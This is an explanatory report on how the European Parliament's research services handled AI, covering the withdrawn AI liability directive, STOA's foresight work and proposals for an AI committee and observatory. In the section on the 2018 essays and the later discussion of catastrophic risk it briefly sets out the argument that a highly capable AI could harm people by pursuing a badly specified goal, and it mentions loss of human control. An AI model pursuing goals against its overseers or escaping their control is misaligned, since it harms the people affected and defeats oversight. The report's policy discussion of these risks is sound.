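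This does not make him wrong, and few people could have done the job without having written about the subject. His criticism of the Commission's analysis is also fairly well supported, because the Scrutiny Board had made much of the same criticism before he published anything. His recommendations have less independent support, since the Board did not suggest a law for all software or a "high-impact" category. Those proposals are his own, though law firms tended to attribute them to EPRS.

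Readers may also mistake Hacker's work for that of two separate authorities. In the October comments, Belgium quoted his 2022 paper on companies that might escape liability by having a person "rubberstamp" a machine's decision, while Latvia cited his EPRS study. EPRS could have reduced this risk by commissioning a second author with a different view, or by mentioning the earlier paper prominently on the study's web page, which gives only his name.

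### Withdrawal and a second study

Voss planned to go ahead with the directive. He and his chief of staff, Kai Zenner, presented a timetable in January 2025, according to Table.Media's *AI liability* (2025). Later that month JURI heard a presentation of the research service's study. MEPs on the internal market committee were divided when they first discussed the directive on 28 January, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity among MEPs*.

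On 3 February, Voss opened a consultation that was to run until 17 March, with a draft report to follow on 4 June. *EU lawmaker canvasses business to weigh scope AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Voss asked in the questionnaire whether AI posed legal challenges that existing rules did not cover, whether liability rules harmed innovation, and whether the directive should become a regulation.

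The last question matches Hacker's recommendation. This is the strongest sign that the study influenced a Member's work, but it is weak evidence because Voss had already called for a regulation in May 2020.

He did not get to use the answers in a report. On 11 February, eight days into the consultation, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The governments' comments from the previous October make that reason believable, although Parliament had not yet settled its own position. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

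In between, JURI received *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study completed in July for the Policy Department for Justice, Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs, not for the EPRS. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, compared four options and ranked strict liability for high-risk systems first and a fault-based rule written specifically for those systems second. He rejected withdrawing the Commission's text because member states would write their own laws, as Germany had already done for automated driving. But he thought adopting the text unchanged would be worse still, since it would help few victims and get in the way of a better law.

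Under Bertolini's preferred rule, the victim would claim from a single operator, who controls the system and profits from it. That operator could insure against the risk, include the cost in its prices and recover money from others in the chain. Bertolini also considered the revised Product Liability Directive inadequate, because liability under it still depends on a product being unsafe and it keeps a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale.

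Bertolini, too, was returning to an earlier position, having argued for strict liability in a study published by the European Parliament (2020) for the same committee. He and Hacker agreed that the Commission had done too little but disagreed about scope. Hacker wanted to cover all software because he considered the high-risk category too narrow, while Bertolini wanted strict liability for that category alone. In ten months JURI had paid for two expert studies that recommended quite different laws, and probably only Hacker's would have covered the café's vacuum cleaner.

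Victims can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The rejected job applicant still has to rely on national liability law and existing rules against discrimination.

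## STOA's foresight work on AI

Most EPRS work on AI starts from a Commission proposal. The STOA panel can start earlier because its Members choose their own subjects. In March 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the panel published four essays with differing views on whether advanced AI was dangerous.

### Who chooses the topics

Eleven of Parliament's committees nominate STOA's 27 Members for renewable terms of two and a half years, according to the panel's *History and mission* page. The vice-president of Parliament responsible for STOA sits on the panel automatically.

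Seats are divided unequally among the committees. An older encyclopedia article, *Science and Technology Options Assessment*, gives the industry and research committee six seats and five other committees, including the internal market committee, three each. That leaves one seat for the vice-president and one for each of the remaining five committees. If this split still holds, the legal affairs and civil liberties committees, which have done much of Parliament's work on AI law, have only one seat each.

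The panel reappointed Christian Ehler, a German Christian Democrat, as chair in October 2024. At the same meeting, Victor Negrescu, the vice-president responsible for STOA, stressed the panel's role in giving Members independent expert assessments, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament's Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024).

Committees and individual Members can suggest topics to the panel. Earlier rules, from when the panel had 15 voting members, already required officials to hire outside researchers through a public call for tenders, according to CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's Scientific and Technological Options Assessment unit*.

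STOA studies usually end with a set of policy options, which may include leaving the law as it is. This suits a panel whose Members come from rival parties and would struggle to agree on a single recommendation. But a long list of options gives a busy MEP little idea of which matters most.

### How foresight works

Scientific foresight means imagining several possible futures for a technology and working out what lawmakers could do now to prepare for them. It differs from forecasting, which means predicting the most likely future.

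STOA decided to seek an explicit foresight role at the end of the 2009–2014 term, according to Van Woensel and Vrščaj (2015). They argued that technologies have "soft impacts" that scientists cannot calculate the way they calculate health risks. One of their examples was a driverless car that takes a child to school alone. Engineers can estimate how often such a car will crash, but that estimate does not settle who should be responsible for a crash.

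The panel had been experimenting with foresight since early 2015, as Van Woensel and Joseph (2017), in *Foresight*, reported. One of its first pilot projects was on cyber-physical systems, which are machines like care robots and driverless vehicles that combine software with physical action. The method had six steps:

1. The panel chose the topic.
2. Technical experts surveyed what the machines could do and what might come next, which is known as horizon scanning.
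3. People from different fields looked for possible effects, including social and ethical ones.
4. The team turned these effects into scenarios, short stories about life with the technology.
5. Legal experts worked backwards from the scenarios to find EU laws that Parliament might need to change.
6. Officials presented the results to Members in a form they could use.

The fifth step, called backcasting, is the most useful to a legislature. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described it as connecting future concerns to "options available to policy-makers today". For the school run, that could mean checking whether car insurance rules assume a driver.

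The robotics project also provides the clearest evidence that Members used STOA's foresight work on AI. In February 2017 Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which the rapporteur Mady Delvaux had drafted for the legal affairs committee. The resolution cites the STOA study, but this is limited evidence of use, as is the citation in the 2020 resolution on liability.

Horizon scanning has been harder for STOA to sustain. A later STOA study tested it with five reports, on the world after Covid-19, disruptive futures, the Green Deal, food and geoengineering. The summary in EPTA's *A framework for foresight intelligence* says that STOA lacks the "working structure, human resources or expertise" to scan continuously, so the team relied on an outside service, Futures Platform. This lack of capacity is a serious weakness for work on AI, because a survey of the field can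 be out of date within months.

### Should we fear artificial intelligence?

The 2018 essays came out of a workshop that the panel member María Teresa Giménez Barbat led on 19 October 2017. The psychologist Steven Pinker opened it by arguing that human life had been getting better and would probably keep improving. Four speakers from different fields then discussed whether optimism about AI was rational (Boucher, 2018, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*).

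Philip Boucher, the STOA official responsible for the project, wrote in an introduction republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles that he gave the speakers "carte blanche" to turn their talks into essays. Parliament's record dates the collection, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), to 26 March. Readers could easily mistake whose views it contains, because the cover of the Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), names only Boucher as author and the four essayists appear on an inside page.

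Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, was the least worried. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), he argued at the workshop that AI was good at specific tasks and would never have the general intelligence needed to pose a significant threat to humanity. In his essay he added that engineers had to develop and test each new ability, which would take more and more effort, so machine intelligence could not suddenly grow out of control.

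Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University, thought the chance of a very bad outcome was too large to ignore. A machine far more capable than people could harm them without hating them, by pursuing a goal that its designers had specified badly.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford, took a position between these two. He expected AI to have large and varied effects, and thought optimism was reasonable if people took care to shape how the technology developed.

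Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, called for a global charter on AI. He also wanted the EU to ban research that risked creating artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer.

Bentley and Häggström disagreed mainly about whether machines could become generally capable, and Bentley's doubts now look mistaken. A single model can now write software, translate and work through scientific problems without developers building each ability separately. The AI Act has a legal category for such models. Whether they could ever threaten humanity is still disputed, but EU policy no longer treats the idea as far-fetched. The code of practice under the Act includes loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most capable models must assess.

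The Act does not include the ban on research into artificial consciousness that Metzinger proposed. He also proposed a global agreement, and in November 2026 Parliament called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. By then, Parliament could have taken the idea from many other sources.

Boucher wrote in his introduction that a rational view of AI would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear". He was less neutral a year later in the briefing *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), where he contrasted tools for diagnosing cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme effects "centuries from now", which he called "a speculated and unlikely future". That may be fair to self-replicating robots, but they are easier to dismiss than Häggström's argument, which depends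 only on a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal. A Member who read only the briefing would not have come across that argument.

### Ethics, data protection and healthcare

By 2020 the Commission was preparing its AI law, and STOA's studies had become more practical. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020) compared the main ethical problems with the guidelines that governments and other bodies had written to address them. The researchers found gaps in how the guidelines dealt with responsibility for harm, the exploitation of workers, energy use and the fair sharing of benefits.

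The AI Act fills some of these gaps. It divides duties between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them, and it requires most providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume. It does little about sharing the benefits of AI, which is more a matter for tax and social policy than for a product safety law.

Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia wrote a study for the panel that year on AI and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They examined two principles that seem to conflict with machine learning. Under purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose cannot freely use it for another, but developers often train models on data collected for other purposes. Under data minimisation, a company should hold no more personal data than it needs, but models tend to improve with more data.

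Sartor and Lagioia thought regulators could interpret both principles flexibly. For example, a developer could satisfy the second by making the people in a dataset harder to identify, without necessarily using fewer records. They concluded that the GDPR did not need major changes but gave companies too little guidance on how to apply it to AI. The AI Act is mostly consistent with the first conclusion. It leaves the GDPR in force, with a narrow exception for developers who need sensitive personal data to correct bias.

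A third publication from 2020, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence*, was a general guide that explained current and speculative techniques and set out possible responses, from regulation to technical and social measures.

The June 2022 study on healthcare, by Karim Lekadir and colleagues, appeared while Parliament was still working on the AI Act. They identified seven kinds of risk, including errors that injure patients, bias against groups missing from the training data, and uncertainty about who is accountable. Their policy options included educating doctors and patients, helping member states with weaker medical AI, and involving patients and clinicians more widely in design.

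The study's most distinctive idea was an "AI passport", a standard record of how developers had built and tested a medical tool, which hospitals would add to as they used the tool. The Act has some similar requirements. Medical AI that counts as high-risk must come with technical documentation and instructions, and it must keep logs automatically. But much of that documentation goes to the authorities and certification bodies, and doctors do not get a single record to consult. The overlap is weak evidence that the study influenced the Act, because the Commission had already proposed documentation and logging a year before the study came out.

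Access to good data is still a problem. The European Science-Media Hub's *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026) describes EUCAIM, an EU-funded project that has gathered more than 60 million medical images from over 150,000 patients, covering close to 20 types of cancer. Researchers can use the images to train and test their models. The collection could reduce the bias that Lekadir's team worried about if the patients are varied enough, though a large number of images does not guarantee that variety.

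### The panel's recent subjects

STOA also publishes "What if" notes, short papers that each discuss a hypothetical question. The list in STOA (2021) includes two from 2018, one on what would happen if algorithms could abide by ethical principles and the other on what would happen if technologies had their own ethical standards. A 2021 note covers what would change if people chose new metaphors for AI. The notes are quick to read and introduce Members to unfamiliar subjects, but they are too short to test an argument the way the 2018 essays did.

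On 9 June 2026 the panel held a workshop on AI tools for citizens. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Civic AI* (2026), the organisers started from the concern that many Europeans see Brussels as distant and hard to understand. Participants discussed which tools could help people follow and influence EU policymaking, and under what conditions they would work.

STOA has paid much less attention to catastrophic risk. In the introduction to its overview, *AI-related activities*, the panel describes AI as having "enormous potential for major future disruption" and discusses the AI Act, a voluntary pact for companies and a report on democracy, but does not mention AI agents or loss of human control. The recent articles from its media hub have a similar emphasis. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), published in November, covers technology with both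 civilian and military uses, but mainly discusses what the EU should fund.

STOA can reply that its Members have asked for work on democracy, health and industry, where Parliament has decisions to make, and that the Commission's AI Office deals with the most capable models. But the panel is meant to look beyond current legislation, and in 2018 it published an argument about extreme risk when far fewer people took the subject seriously.

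### Other ways of reaching Members and the public

The European Science-Media Hub is the panel's main outlet for a general audience. It tries to bring scientists, journalists and policymakers together through articles, interviews and a summer school. During the 2019–2024 term STOA also had a Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which gave its AI studies and events a common label.

The panel also belongs to European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), a network founded in 1990 for bodies that advise parliaments on science and technology. Through EPTA, STOA's small Brussels office can draw on work done for the German, French or Norwegian parliaments. The network has little central structure, and its reports, including one on AI and democracy published in 2024, are joint products, so they are poor evidence of what STOA itself has achieved.

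### A new committee or an observatory

Two recent initiatives raise doubts about how much Members rely on the panel for AI. In *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups, Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues (2026) asked for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. The 45 signatories warned about the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence and "eventually artificial superintelligence". That subject is much closer to Häggström's essay than to the panel's recent events.

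They listed "systematic monitoring of technological developments" first among the things a committee would make possible. That is very close to STOA's job, yet they did not mention STOA, even though Negrescu is the vice-president responsible for it. They may have wanted powers STOA lacks, since a committee can amend draft laws and question commissioners in public. Still, it is odd to ask for better monitoring without explaining why the existing arrangement is inadequate.

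The second initiative came from the constitutional affairs committee. On 12 November 2026 Parliament adopted its resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). MEPs wanted AI in the EU institutions to remain under human oversight and never to replace political responsibility. They also called for a "European Parliament AI observatory", a unit that would help committees evaluate AI laws after adoption and study how AI affects democracy and the balance between the institutions. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) describes the observatory as budget-neutral.

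The rapporteur, the Greek Christian Democrat Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, had set out the idea in more detail in March, in his draft report on the institutional aspects of AI (Kefalogiannis, 2026). He proposed a permanent structure inside Parliament's administration that would serve every committee. It would look for gaps and overlaps in EU law, track the AI systems that Parliament itself uses, and help monitor AI in elections. He also wanted it to have a seat at meetings of the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate their work on the Act. In April the committee asked national parliaments whether they saw a need for such a body, according to the European Parliament's *Invitation to the Inter-parliamentary Committee Meeting*.

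Neither Kefalogiannis's draft nor the press accounts of the adopted text assign STOA or EPRS a role in the observatory. The draft comes closest in proposing to build on "existing expertise and existing services". Kefalogiannis said the new unit should not duplicate the Commission's AI Office, but he did not address the more obvious overlap within Parliament, where EPRS already evaluates laws in force and STOA studies the effects of new technology.

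The resolution does not create the observatory, because Parliament's Bureau, which consists of the president and vice-presidents, decides how the administration is organised. If the Bureau sets up the observatory without new money, the staff will have to come from existing departments, and EPRS is an obvious source.
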